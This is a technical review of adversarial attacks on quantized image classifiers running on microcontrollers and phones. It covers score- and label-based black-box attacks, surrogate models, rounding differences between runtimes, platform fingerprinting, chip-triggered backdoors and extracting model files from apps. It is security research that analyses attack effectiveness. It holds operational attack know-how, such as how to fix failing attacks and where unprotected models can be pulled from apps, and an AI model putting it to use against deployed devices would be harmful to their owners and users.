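ZOO adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack for attackers who can't compute gradients, by estimating slopes one pixel value at a time. It needs the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable other class, and works by reducing the gap between their logarithms. Logarithms help because a trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. A full gradient takes thousands of queries, so the attack picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates a slope for each with two queries, adjusts those values and repeats with another 128.

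On a full-precision CIFAR-10 network, *ZOO* (2017) reports success on every picture, with an average L2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner with true gradients. One run of 1,000 iterations uses 256,000 queries, and the attack may repeat the run up to nine times to tune the constant c.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The L∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift every value up or down by the full budget ε. At each step, it picks a square at random and sets the perturbation across the whole square to either +ε or −ε in each color channel. It then makes one query to get the new scores, and keeps the square only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first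 misclassification.

Andriushchenko and colleagues say that this attack doesn't rely on local gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Costa and Pinto's experiments test this claim. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they attacked it directly and when they transferred adversarial examples made on the 32-bit network. Without an attack, accuracy was about 88% at all three precisions.

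| Attack | 32-bit, direct | 16-bit, direct | 16-bit, transferred | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 72.0 | 31.3 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square L2 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square L∞ | 6.1 | 16.4 | 37.4 | 82.3 | 29.9 |

ZOO had no effect on the 8-bit network and didn't change a single pixel. If Costa and Pinto kept the attack's original probe size of 0.0001, the probes were too small to register. One brightness level is 0.0039, or 39 times as much, so both probes round back to the original picture and the device returns the same scores twice. In that case, running a thousand iterations instead of ten would have made no difference. An attacker could use a probe of several whole levels instead. SPSA's larger probes worked against Bernhard and colleagues' 2- to 4-bit networks, although those networks kept their input and output layers in full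 precision. The 87.5% therefore reflects ZOO's settings more than the network.

Rounded output scores are a likelier cause of Square L∞'s failure than input rounding. The attack's budget was 0.015, almost four brightness levels, so its changes survive input rounding and reach the network. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, and a square lowers this to 0.9990. With floating-point scores, the attack detects the drop and keeps the square. An 8-bit output has only 256 possible values, so both probabilities round to the same one, and the attack discards a square that helped.

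Several of Costa and Pinto's figures fit this explanation. At 16 bits, where the steps are 256 times finer, attacking their three networks directly worked better than transferring examples to them, but at 8 bits it worked worse. On the person detector, for example, direct attacks left 40.8% accuracy at 16 bits and 86.0% at 8 bits, while transferred attacks left 63.2% and 67.7%. The share of zeros in their estimated gradients is also nearly the same at 32 and 16 bits but much higher at 8. Square L∞ changed an average of 1,126 of the 3,072 values on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, compared with 3,046 on the 32-bit one, which suggests that it discarded most of the changes it tried at 8 bits. The attack doesn't need a gradient, as Andriushchenko and colleagues say, but it does need scores that respond to small improvements.

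Running Square L∞ on the full-precision parent instead of the device lowers the 8-bit network's accuracy by a further 52 points. Much of that gain probably comes from seeing unrounded scores. The 52-point figure also understates how much the parent helps an attacker, because Square stops as soon as it succeeds, so many of its examples lie barely past the parent's decision boundary and fail on the device. An attacker who has the parent can compute gradients and doesn't need Square. AutoAttack, run on the parent, lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy more than Square did, with about a quarter of Square's budget.

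### Attacks that use only the label

An attacker without the parent can also do better than 82.3%. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, typically random noise, and moves it toward the original picture while keeping the model's answer wrong.

At each step, the attack first makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it makes a small move toward the original and checks again. It undoes any move that brings back the correct label. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them leave the label wrong, the rate expected if the decision boundary were flat at that scale. The search ends when the moves toward the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

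Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, make more direct use of the observation that decision boundaries are nearly flat close to a picture. Their attack finds a point on the boundary by binary search, adds N random noise vectors ηᵢ to it, and asks the device for the label of each noisy copy. It then estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary as

w ≈ (1/N) Σ ρᵢηᵢ

where ρᵢ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. In two dimensions, suppose that the noise (1, 2) gives a wrong label and (−2, 1) gives the correct one. The attack flips the second vector to (2, −1), and the average of the two is (1.5, 0.5), which points toward the wrong side. A real picture has thousands of dimensions and needs many more samples, so the attack can restrict the noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns. It then moves from the original picture in the estimated direction until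 the label changes, and repeats the process from the new boundary point.

Both attacks worked on all three versions of Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 network.

| Network | Accuracy under Boundary (%) | L2 size | Accuracy under GeoDA (%) | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7.7 | 0.19 | 11.0 | 0.77 |
| 16-bit | 8.0 | 0.21 | 22.0 | 1.72 |
| 8-bit | 6.5 | 1.38 | 13.0 | 2.08 |

Quantization to 8 bits didn't stop the Boundary attack from fooling the network, but it made the attack's perturbations seven times as large. The typical change per pixel value rose from about one brightness level to about six. The largest change to any one value averaged 0.08, or 20 levels, so many of these examples would exceed the usual L∞ budget of eight levels.

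Costa and Pinto take the larger distances as evidence that pictures lie farther from the decision boundary in an 8-bit network, but their own transfer results make this doubtful. AutoAttack's examples had an average L2 size of 0.17, or about 0.22 if input rounding turned every change into one full level, and they fooled the 8-bit network on most pictures. Adversarial examples must therefore exist much closer to the original pictures than the ones Boundary found. The coffee-plant network shows the same gap. Boundary's perturbations on the 8-bit version had an average L2 size of 25.56, while transferred examples from the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner, with a size of 2.42, cut its accuracy to 3.3%.

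Boundary's search probably stalls too far from the original image. As it gets closer, its steps shrink below half a brightness level, so after rounding the device receives the same picture repeatedly. An attacker who knows that the input is 8-bit could search in whole levels instead.

Brendel and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind get around gradient masking, and they demonstrated it on defensive distillation, a defense that trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. FGSM failed on their distilled CIFAR-10 network, while Boundary succeeded with perturbations only about 1.5 times as large as on an ordinary network. Costa and Pinto's distilled networks behaved the same way at 32 bits, where Boundary cut accuracy to 4.5%, but not at 8 bits, where it left accuracy at 80.0%. GeoDA, which uses the same labels, cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 3.0%, but with an L2 perturbation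 size of 4.32. That is too large to count against the network at any usual budget, but the result suggests that Boundary failed at least partly because of its search.

Neither attack had any effect on the person detector, whose accuracy stayed at 91% at every precision. Square L2, which uses the scores, cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 64.6%. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that these methods don't work on the decision boundary of a two-class network. A simpler explanation for Boundary's failure is that it never found a starting point. A person detector may give nearly all random noise the same label, and the attack can't start from noise that gets the correct label. Brendel and colleagues' targeted version starts from any picture of the class the attacker wants, so with two classes, someone who wants to hide a person can start from a photograph of an empty room. The lack of a starting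 point wouldn't explain everything, since noise should have worked for at least one of the two classes, so something else may also have gone wrong in the experiment.

### Training a surrogate on the device's answers

All these attacks start over with each new image. An attacker can instead use one set of queries to train a surrogate model, then use the surrogate to make any number of adversarial examples without querying the device again.

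An attacker can train a surrogate from the device's labels alone, whereas the ZOO attack depends on small differences between scores, which an 8-bit device hides. Surrogates looked like the weaker option when *ZOO* tested them against a full-precision CIFAR-10 target, using surrogates trained on 150 images and synthetic variations of them. FGSM examples made on the surrogate fooled the target 76.1% of the time and Carlini-Wagner examples 25.3%, while the ZOO attack succeeded 100% of the time.

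Huckelberry and colleagues trained their surrogates with the network-copying method from *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018). The attacker sends unlabeled pictures to the target, records its answers and trains a new network on the pictures, using those answers as labels. In the 2018 paper, copies trained on pictures from outside the target's field reached at least 93.7% of the original network's performance, and adding relevant pictures raised this to at least 98.6%.

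Huckelberry and colleagues gave their attacker more favorable data, 50,000 pictures from the target's own training set. They trained two surrogates for each target, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV1, for ten passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates matched the 8-bit target's predictions on 82.7% and 83.8% of pictures. The surrogates are ordinary floating-point networks, so FGSM and PGD work on them as usual. With a budget of 8/255, PGD examples cut the 8-bit target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM examples cut it to 50.0%.

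The ResNet-50 surrogate agreed with the target 83% of the time and with the true labels 83.0% of the time, so it seems to have learned the task more than the target's peculiarities. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-10's own labels, without queries, might have matched the target about as well, but Huckelberry and colleagues don't report that comparison. Queries are most useful to an attacker who has images but no labels.

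The results on person detection were much weaker. FGSM cut the 8-bit detector's accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%, and PGD cut it to 75.7%. Random guessing would score about 50%. Huckelberry and colleagues acknowledge that Square L2 did more damage in Costa and Pinto's tests, but it needs the scores and made much larger changes to single pixel values. Huckelberry and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results. The first is that a picture has to move farther to cross the boundary when there are only two classes, because no other class is nearby. This is hard to reconcile with Costa and Pinto's person detector, which AutoAttack reduced to 2.2% accuracy with a budget about an eighth as large. The second explanation is more convincing. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a choice among ten classes can carry 3.3 bits, so the surrogate had less to learn from. The person-detection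 surrogates were only 70% to 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target.

These weaker surrogates were in one sense better copies. The MobileNetV1 surrogate agreed with the 8-bit detector on 82.1% of pictures but with the true labels on only 72.0%. If both figures come from the same pictures, the surrogate must have repeated about 85% of the target's mistakes. Agreement was about the same for both tasks, but PGD did more than four times as much damage on CIFAR-10, so agreement with the target is a poor guide to how well a surrogate's examples will transfer.

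### How long the queries take

Queries to a microcontroller are slow. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three STMicroelectronics boards and multiplied to estimate the total time for each attack. The table gives these totals in hours for CIFAR-10.

| Board | Surrogate | Square L∞ | Square L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 | 67.8 | 135.6 |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 | 35.3 | 70.6 |
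| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 18.5 |

For person detection, the queries for the surrogate take 2.2, 1.2 and 0.5 hours on the three boards. The fastest board takes the same time for both tasks because its camera delivers at most 30 pictures a second, and the network can process them at that rate in both cases.

The surrogate's advantage in this table depends on the number of pictures. The hours for Square assume 1,000 pictures at 1,000 or 2,000 queries each, for a total of one or two million queries. This is a worst case, since Square stops as soon as it succeeds. At these rates, 50,000 queries are enough for Square to attack 25 to 50 pictures. Attacking a single picture with Square L∞ takes at most 1,000 queries, or about four minutes on the slowest board and half a minute on the fastest.

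The Boundary attack needs more queries, but the device only has to return a label. Brendel and colleagues found that the attack needed about 1.2 million queries to converge on an ImageNet network, which would take 81 hours on the slowest board and 11 on the fastest. They also found that the perturbation becomes hard to see long before that. In one of their targeted examples, about 10,000 queries removed every visible trace of the starting picture, which would take about 40 minutes on the slowest board and under six on the fastest. The attack may need a different number of queries on small CIFAR-10 networks, so these times are rough.

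Later attacks need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) presents a hard-label attack that compares two directions at one well-chosen distance from the picture, instead of measuring the exact distance to the boundary in each direction. The attack outperformed four earlier hard-label attacks on six ImageNet networks.

An attacker who needs one particular picture to fool the device is therefore better off querying the device about that picture. The queries also show whether the example works, while an attacker relying on the surrogate alone can't tell which 38% of the altered pictures the device still gets right. The surrogate is better for an attacker who has many pictures to alter or who will soon lose access to the device.

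The two approaches can also work together. Rahmati and colleagues describe a version of GeoDA that draws its noise with covariance

Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, g is the boundary direction taken from another model, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attack explores other directions. An attacker could take g from a surrogate and spend further queries only on the pictures where the surrogate's own examples fail.

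### Is the surrogate attack specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim that their attack exploits weaknesses of quantized implementations rather than general weaknesses of the model. They ran the same attack on full-precision versions of their targets, so their results can be used to test this claim. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each target lost.

| Task and attack | 8-bit target | 32-bit target |
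|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Person detection, PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detection, FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |

The attack does almost the same damage at both precisions. The differences are at most 2.7 points and could easily be chance, because with 1,000 test pictures, each accuracy under attack is uncertain by about 1.5 points. In one of the four rows, the full-precision network lost more accuracy. Huckelberry and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 examples transfer equally well to both versions, and they attribute the differences on person detection to randomness in the attacks.

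Their claim rests instead on a comparison with other attacks. Square L∞ cut the accuracy of the full-precision CIFAR-10 network by 82.2 points, far more than the surrogate attack did, but cut that of the 8-bit network by only 5.2. The surrogate attack had nearly the same effect on both networks, so it outranks Square L∞ on the 8-bit one only because Square L∞ is weaker there. This supports their narrower point that an 8-bit network can look robust because the attacks used to test it don't suit it, but it isn't evidence of a weakness that only quantized networks have.

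They also suggest that the surrogate attack falls behind on full-precision networks because it still assumes the target is quantized, but nothing in the attack depends on quantization. The surrogate is a floating-point network that gets only labels from the target, and the quantized and full-precision versions of the target mostly give the same labels.

The attacks also used different perturbation sizes, so the surrogate attack's reported lead of more than 20 points over the best score-based attack doesn't compare attacks of equal strength. Huckelberry and colleagues took the results for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who had tuned each one against the full-precision network. The surrogate attack had an L∞ budget of 0.031, while Square L∞ had 0.015. With twice the budget, Square L∞ might have done better on the 8-bit network, though rounded scores would still have hampered it. Square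 L2 and Boundary had no L∞ limit, and their largest changes averaged 0.22 and 0.08 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network.

The results are consistent with Costa and Pinto's finding of poor transfer to quantized networks, although Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that they contradict it. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget, and so does AutoAttack, which also transferred well in Costa and Pinto's study.

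The experiment shows that hiding the weights and scores of an 8-bit classifier doesn't protect it from an attacker with suitable pictures and a few hours of access. On CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels were enough to make adversarial examples that fool the device on more than half of new pictures, with no further queries. Access to the full-precision parent still allows a much stronger attack. Costa and Pinto's examples from the parent reduced a nearly identical 8-bit network to 9.8% accuracy, compared with 38.0% in this experiment, and needed only about an eighth of the perturbation budget.

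## Does it matter which software and chip run the model?

The software and chip usually matter little if the attacker already has the quantized model. Two digital devices that run the same 8-bit file give the same answer on nearly every input, and an adversarial example that goes well past the decision boundary will normally fool both. The remaining small differences can make an example that stops right at the boundary fail, and sometimes let an attacker tell the devices apart. The chip matters more if it is analog, because no two copies of an analog chip compute exactly the same function.

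### How one file gives two answers

A post on Google's AI developer forum, *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, sets out the steps of an integer convolution:

acc = Σ (xᵢ − z₁)(wᵢ − z₂) + b

q = clamp(round(M · acc) + z₃)

These are the steps from the earlier two-input neuron, plus a bias b in the 32-bit sum. The zero-points of the input, weights and output are z₁, z₂ and z₃, and each output channel has its own multiplier M. A chip that supports only one scale per layer can't run such a file, so the developer would have to convert the network again, which would produce different integer weights.

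Integers add up to the same total in any order, so there is little reason for the sum to differ between chips unless it overflows. Intel's guide to oneDNN, its library of neural network operations, says some older processors multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the products in only 16 bits. Two products of 255 × 127 come to 64,770, but a signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, so the processor loses almost half the value. OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround* recommends seven-bit weights on these processors, which keeps the total to at most 255 × 64 × 2 = 32,640. It also says the only way to detect the problem is to compare an affected processor with an unaffected one. An attacker who simulates a microcontroller on an old desktop computer could therefore cause this overflow without noticing.

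Rescaling causes more trouble. Suppose M is 0.03, which the chip represents as 0.96 divided by 2⁵, and the sum is 783. Some software rounds once and some rounds twice:

- Single rounding: 783 × 0.03 = 23.49, which rounds to 23.
- Double rounding: 783 × 0.96 = 751.68, which rounds to 752. Then 752 / 32 = 23.5, which rounds to 24.

The developer veblush reports on GitHub, in *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, that TensorFlow Lite Micro's reference code rounds twice, while the optimized code in TensorFlow Lite rounds once. As a result, about 1.8% of values come out one unit off. This is roughly the expected rate, since the two methods disagree on about one sum in 64 with a five-bit shift. veblush calls this a "validation trap" because developers check a model in Python with one rounding rule and then ship it on a device that uses the other. An attacker who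 tests adversarial examples in Python faces the same mismatch.

The rounding rule can even change from layer to layer. *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, another forum post, describes a test in which the reference interpreter in TensorFlow 2.21.0 rounded once for ordinary convolutions and fully connected layers, but twice for additions, multiplications and depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately. This may explain why the hand-written copy of the integer arithmetic in the first post matched TensorFlow Lite exactly on depthwise convolutions but was about 1% off in many values on ordinary ones.

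Software libraries can also differ in how they round numbers exactly halfway between two integers. Palangpour (2017), in *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp*, noticed that TensorFlow seemed to round these numbers up, while gemmlowp, a Google library for low-precision arithmetic, rounded them away from zero. Both rules round 2.5 to 3, but the first rounds −2.5 to −2 and the second rounds it to −3.

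Runtimes also fuse operations to save time, which removes a rounding step. If a layer adds two values of 1.4, rounding each one first gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a fused operation adds them first and rounds 2.8 to 3. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* allows for slight hardware deviations and for implementations that don't always match bit for bit.

Finally, a runtime may compute some layers in floating point because the chip has no suitable integer operation. The order of the additions can then change even a plain sum. Near 1, 32-bit floats have steps of about 0.00000012. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice leaves it at 1, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.0000001, and adding that to 1 moves it up a step. Such floating-point differences are very common and tiny, while integer differences are rarer but each is a whole quantization step.

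### When one unit changes the class

If the last layer doubles the value that came out as 23 or 24 above to get the score for "cat", and the score for "dog" is 47, the two devices give different answers. The first computes 46 for "cat" and answers "dog", while the second computes 48 and answers "cat". If the score for "dog" were 60, both would answer "dog". *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless when the leading class has a large margin.

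Most attacks produce margins that are large by this standard. PGD with a budget of 8/255 can move each of 3,072 inputs by up to eight units in directions chosen to raise the loss. A different rounding rule moves about one value in 55 by one unit, and those changes are unrelated to the attacker's goal. Such small changes should rarely undo an attack unless it left the image almost exactly on the decision boundary.

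### How often simulation misleads an attacker

The table breaks down the 95% to 98% agreement that Rehman and Shafique found between their simulated 8-bit EEG decoders and the same decoders running on a Jetson Orin Nano.

| | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction, clean signals (%) | 97.42 | 94.91 |
| Same prediction, attacked signals (%) | 97.84 | 94.98 |
| Change in clean accuracy on the device (points) | −0.23 | −0.93 |
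| Change in accuracy under attack on the device (points) | +0.19 | +0.54 |

The last row matters most to an attacker. About 5% of ShallowConvNet's predictions on attacked signals changed, but its accuracy rose by only half a point, so most of the changes must have canceled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The decoders classify only about 59% of clean signals correctly, which suggests that many signals lie close to a decision boundary. A more accurate classifier might match its simulation more often.

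The test covers all nine people but only one of the three random seeds. EEGNet kept one of its convolutions in floating point. ShallowConvNet, which ran its main computations in integers, agreed less with the simulation than EEGNet did, so a fully integer device might differ somewhat more. EEGNet's 8-bit version took 2.09 times as long to run as the full-precision one, partly because it had to convert between formats, so a developer might well not ship it.

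An older experiment on a phone supports the same conclusion. In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021) made adversarial examples for three ImageNet networks on a computer, saved them as ordinary image files and tested them on an HTC U11. They used TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, each with and without 8-bit quantization.

For unquantized networks, FGSM and BIM worked about as well on the phone as on the computer. The clearest drop was for the Boundary attack, which stops at the decision boundary. Its success rate against PyTorch's MobileNetV2 fell by 12.5%. Quantization made a bigger difference than the move to the phone, lowering success rates by a median of 2.4% for BIM, 3.6% for FGSM and 23.8% for Boundary.

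Eslami Abyane and Hemmati found that neither framework was consistently more robust, but their comparison can't isolate the runtime's effect. The TensorFlow and PyTorch networks came from different collections and had different weights, and the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses appeared on the computer. They tested only one phone because they assumed the device doesn't matter when the library is the same.

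Hao and colleagues' face-recognition attack succeeded on an Arm processor, which is further evidence that simulation is good enough. Nobody seems to have measured agreement on a microcontroller with a fully integer runtime, the case where the rounding rules above would matter most.

General hardware surveys can give a more alarming impression. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 test models across AI accelerators. Outputs differed from the baseline for 0.2% of models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend and 14.1% on a Mac. Some mismatches come from faulty operators or from unstable inputs that make one chip return infinity and another "not a number". These figures count models with any inconsistent output, so they don't estimate how often an adversarial example would fail.

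### Inputs that split two devices

Some attackers deliberately search for "boundary samples", pictures that get one label on one type of processor and a different label on others. The search in *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) follows the gradient toward the decision boundary and takes smaller steps as the top class's lead shrinks. Once the lead is below about one in a million, the search runs the model on every candidate processor and keeps adjusting the picture until one of them gives a different label from the rest.

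Researchers searched for altered pictures that would single out one of four families of AMD and Intel processors. The search succeeded for 70.5% of starting pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing pictures, and 28.25% from CIFAR-10. A model's owner could use such a picture to check whether a customer runs the model on licensed hardware. But by a rough calculation from the reported distortions, at least three-quarters of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures typically differ from the originals by less than half a brightness level per pixel value. An 8-bit camera input would round most of that difference away.

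In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by computing gradients only at valid 8-bit images. They looked for "Chimera examples", which make one network give different answers on different math libraries. The attack pushes the image toward a different class for each library, which keeps it near the boundary. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced different answers on a pair of libraries.

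| Search method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, two processor libraries | CIFAR-10, processor and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera search | 19.19 | 13.61 | 95.26 |
| Boundary samples | 0 | 1.41 | 67.38 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |

The last row is the most useful for ordinary attacks. Two libraries almost always gave the same result on Carlini-Wagner examples, even though these should be unusually sensitive to the platform because the attack looks for the smallest change that works. The GPU stands out because PyTorch uses separate convolution code for it, while the processor libraries seem to share theirs and differ only in the last few layers.

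All these networks used 32-bit floating point. In an integer network, two devices with the same rounding rules would give identical outputs, so an attacker would have no difference to exploit. If the rules differed, the outputs could differ more than in floating point, but these experiments didn't test that case.

The attacker also needs the model and every library involved. Someone with that much access could more easily use Hao and colleagues' DIVA attack, which exploits the difference between a full-precision network and its 8-bit version. That difference is much larger than the one between two math libraries.

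### Identifying the platform from its answers

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) asked how much an outsider can learn about a platform from a model's outputs alone. One of their two methods uses border inputs, which resemble boundary samples, and needs only the model's output label. The other trains a classifier on the bit patterns of the model's scores.

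When the attacker has a copy of the model, the second method works well. The test used the language model Llama 3.1 8B in 18 combinations of three Nvidia GPUs, two 16-bit formats and three versions of the attention code. With 256 requests, the classifier picked the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

Some platforms can't be told apart because they do the same arithmetic. Neither method could distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti. *FloatDoor* (2026) similarly reports that four Apple chips were indistinguishable when a language model ran on their main processors but distinguishable when it ran on their graphics processors. An attacker testing examples on a stand-in can therefore sometimes use a different chip, as long as it computes the same results.

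An attacker who doesn't have the model can learn less from its outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on one vision network, then used it to guess which of seven number formats other vision networks used. They scored it with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance was 0.144.

| Number format | F1 score across six training networks |
|---|---|
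| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.80–1.00 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.80–1.00 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.20–0.64 |
| 32-bit | 0.00–1.00 |

So the format most common on small devices is among the harder ones to recognize. The method also needs detailed scores, which many devices don't return. If a device returns 8-bit scores, the attacker hardly needs a classifier, because scores limited to 256 evenly spaced values reveal the output format.

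*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why inference systems are easier to fingerprint when they run language models. These models perform so many operations for each answer that small deviations build up, and even a short question can produce different outputs on different systems. A tiny image classifier performs far fewer operations, so deviations have much less opportunity to build up.

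### Backdoors that depend on the chip

An attacker who can alter the model can make an otherwise harmless numerical difference change its prediction. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, planted backdoors that make a model misclassify a chosen, unmodified picture on one Nvidia GPU and classify it correctly on another.

In a simple example of the differences they exploit, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 came out as 0.99999994 on an A100 GPU and 0.99999905 on an H100. To turn such a gap into a different label, they first retrain the model slightly so that the decision boundary passes very close to the chosen picture. They then reorder some weights, which changes the order of the additions, or flip up to five bits in the parameters, and keep a version for which the two GPUs give different labels. On a vision transformer, moving the boundary alone worked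 56% of the time, and the full method worked 96%.

Across three networks, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every pair of GPUs except one pair that computed identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An inspector who tests a suspicious picture on a development machine would therefore see nothing wrong.

Most of this literature assumes an attacker who can alter only inputs and so could not use this method. A supplier or someone who uploads a model to a public site could. Quantization would probably disrupt the attack, though. Running the altered 32-bit models in mixed precision cut its success rate to between 10% and 25%, and a single step of further training on clean data cut it to 6% or less. Converting a model to 8-bit integers changes it much more than mixed precision does. An attacker who supplies the finished integer file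 would avoid that problem, but the experiments used only floating-point models on large GPUs.

### Analog chips

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing current through it. This saves energy because the chip doesn't have to move the weights to a processor. But when the developer programs the cells, their conductance doesn't exactly match the intended values, and this error stays fixed until somebody reprograms the chip. The conductance also fluctuates afterward, which adds an error that changes with every use.

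In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran a small CIFAR-10 network on an IBM chip of this kind. The network classified 84.3% of clean pictures correctly, about four percentage points fewer than in floating point. They compared an attacker who made adversarial examples on a software model of the chip with one who had full access to the chip itself.

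Even with full access, the second attacker can't simply read off the weights. For each block of memory cells, Lammie and colleagues sent in 2,000 random inputs x, measured the outputs ỹ, and looked for the weights Ĝ that best explained them:

Ĝ = argmin Σ ‖Ĝx − ỹ‖₂

They recorded the inputs to each layer, computed straight-through gradients in floating point from these estimated weights, and ran PGD. They also tried OnePixel, an attack that changes a single pixel and needs only the scores.

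The attacker with access to the chip did better than the one with the software model. Both did worse than an attacker targeting a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Lammie and colleagues plot these results as curves and give few exact figures, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

Part of the apparent robustness may come from the difficulty of attacking a noisy system. PGD gets a slightly different gradient each time it runs the chip, and an attacker could average over many runs to reduce the noise. Lammie and colleagues don't describe doing this, but they found in simulation that fixed and changing noise gave about the same robustness when both reduced accuracy by the same amount. This suggests that fluctuation isn't the whole explanation.

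They also argue that adversarial examples made this way are specific to one chip and therefore useless for attacking many chips at once. That seems too strong, since examples made on the software model, which doesn't copy any particular chip, also fooled a real chip, although such generic attacks work less well on analog hardware.

### What knowing the chip is worth

On a digital device, an attacker who has the integer model needs the exact runtime and chip mainly to predict borderline cases. These can matter if the attacker has only one chance to show the device a picture, or must keep the perturbation as small as possible. Otherwise, the attacker can keep running PGD after the simulated label changes, until the wrong class's score leads by several units. This makes the rounding rule almost irrelevant, though it may take a slightly larger perturbation.

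An attacker who knows the chip and runtime without having the model can narrow down the number format and rounding rules, but learns nothing about the weights. The attacker could build a surrogate that rounds exactly as the device does and still has the wrong decision boundary. Pictures from the right domain and a few hours of queries help far more than a copy of the chip. A copy helps even less on analog hardware, because the copy's errors differ from the target's, and the attacker needs access to the target to learn the weights it actually uses.

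## How could an attacker obtain the model from a device?

An attacker can often copy the model file straight out of a phone app. Copying a model from a microcontroller is harder if the manufacturer has turned on read-out protection, which stops outsiders from reading the chip's memory. An attacker who can't read the memory can still measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while the network runs. Researchers have recovered architectures and class scores this way, but complete sets of weights only from small networks or under idealized conditions.

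### What is already public

An attacker can often learn a model's architecture from public sources. MLPerf Tiny's reference networks are free to download with their trained weights, so an attacker would not need to extract the model from a product that used one unchanged. Most manufacturers probably train on their own data, but many start from a published design. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker already knows the exact architecture, because architectures are often public or easy to infer.

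An attacker can use a chip's part number to find its data sheet, which gives the memory size and sometimes the number formats. Many runtimes also have public source code, which shows how the device scales and rounds numbers.

An attacker can also look for a related model that is public. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes how Huang and colleagues compared models in Android apps with models in the public collection TensorFlow Hub to prepare attacks on the apps. A related model is a weak substitute for the model itself, though, as Zhou and colleagues showed by comparing the two.

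### Model files in phone apps

An Android app is an archive that anyone can download and unpack. If the model inside is unprotected, the attacker gets the architecture, the integer weights, and every scale and zero-point without needing access to a device. Tools such as REOM can then convert the file into a differentiable model.

Estimates of how many apps expose their models vary with the method. Zhou and colleagues found TensorFlow Lite software in 674 of the 173,905 apps they examined and extracted a model from 244 of those 674, or 36%. They unpacked each app and searched for files with the usual extension, so they would have missed models that an app encrypts, renames or downloads later.

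*NeuroDeX* summarizes results from Sun and colleagues, who found that 41% of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models. Among apps that did, 66% of the models could still be extracted. If both figures come from the same set of apps, about 80% of those apps had models that could be extracted.

The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports similar results from larger efforts. One team extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another built DeMistify, a tool that extracts a model and writes a script to run it, which worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). Encryption offers limited protection because an app has to decrypt its model before using it, and the attacker controls the phone.

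The newest figures are for the models Apple builds into its operating systems. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model and weight files from six system images and two devices. They found unencrypted weights in 368 of them, about a third.

That share is a rough estimate. For compiled models, the test looks for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so it could miss a model that stores only 8-bit weights. Also, 43 of the 281 weight files it flagged passed only on samples in which every number was the same, which is weak evidence that they contain weights.

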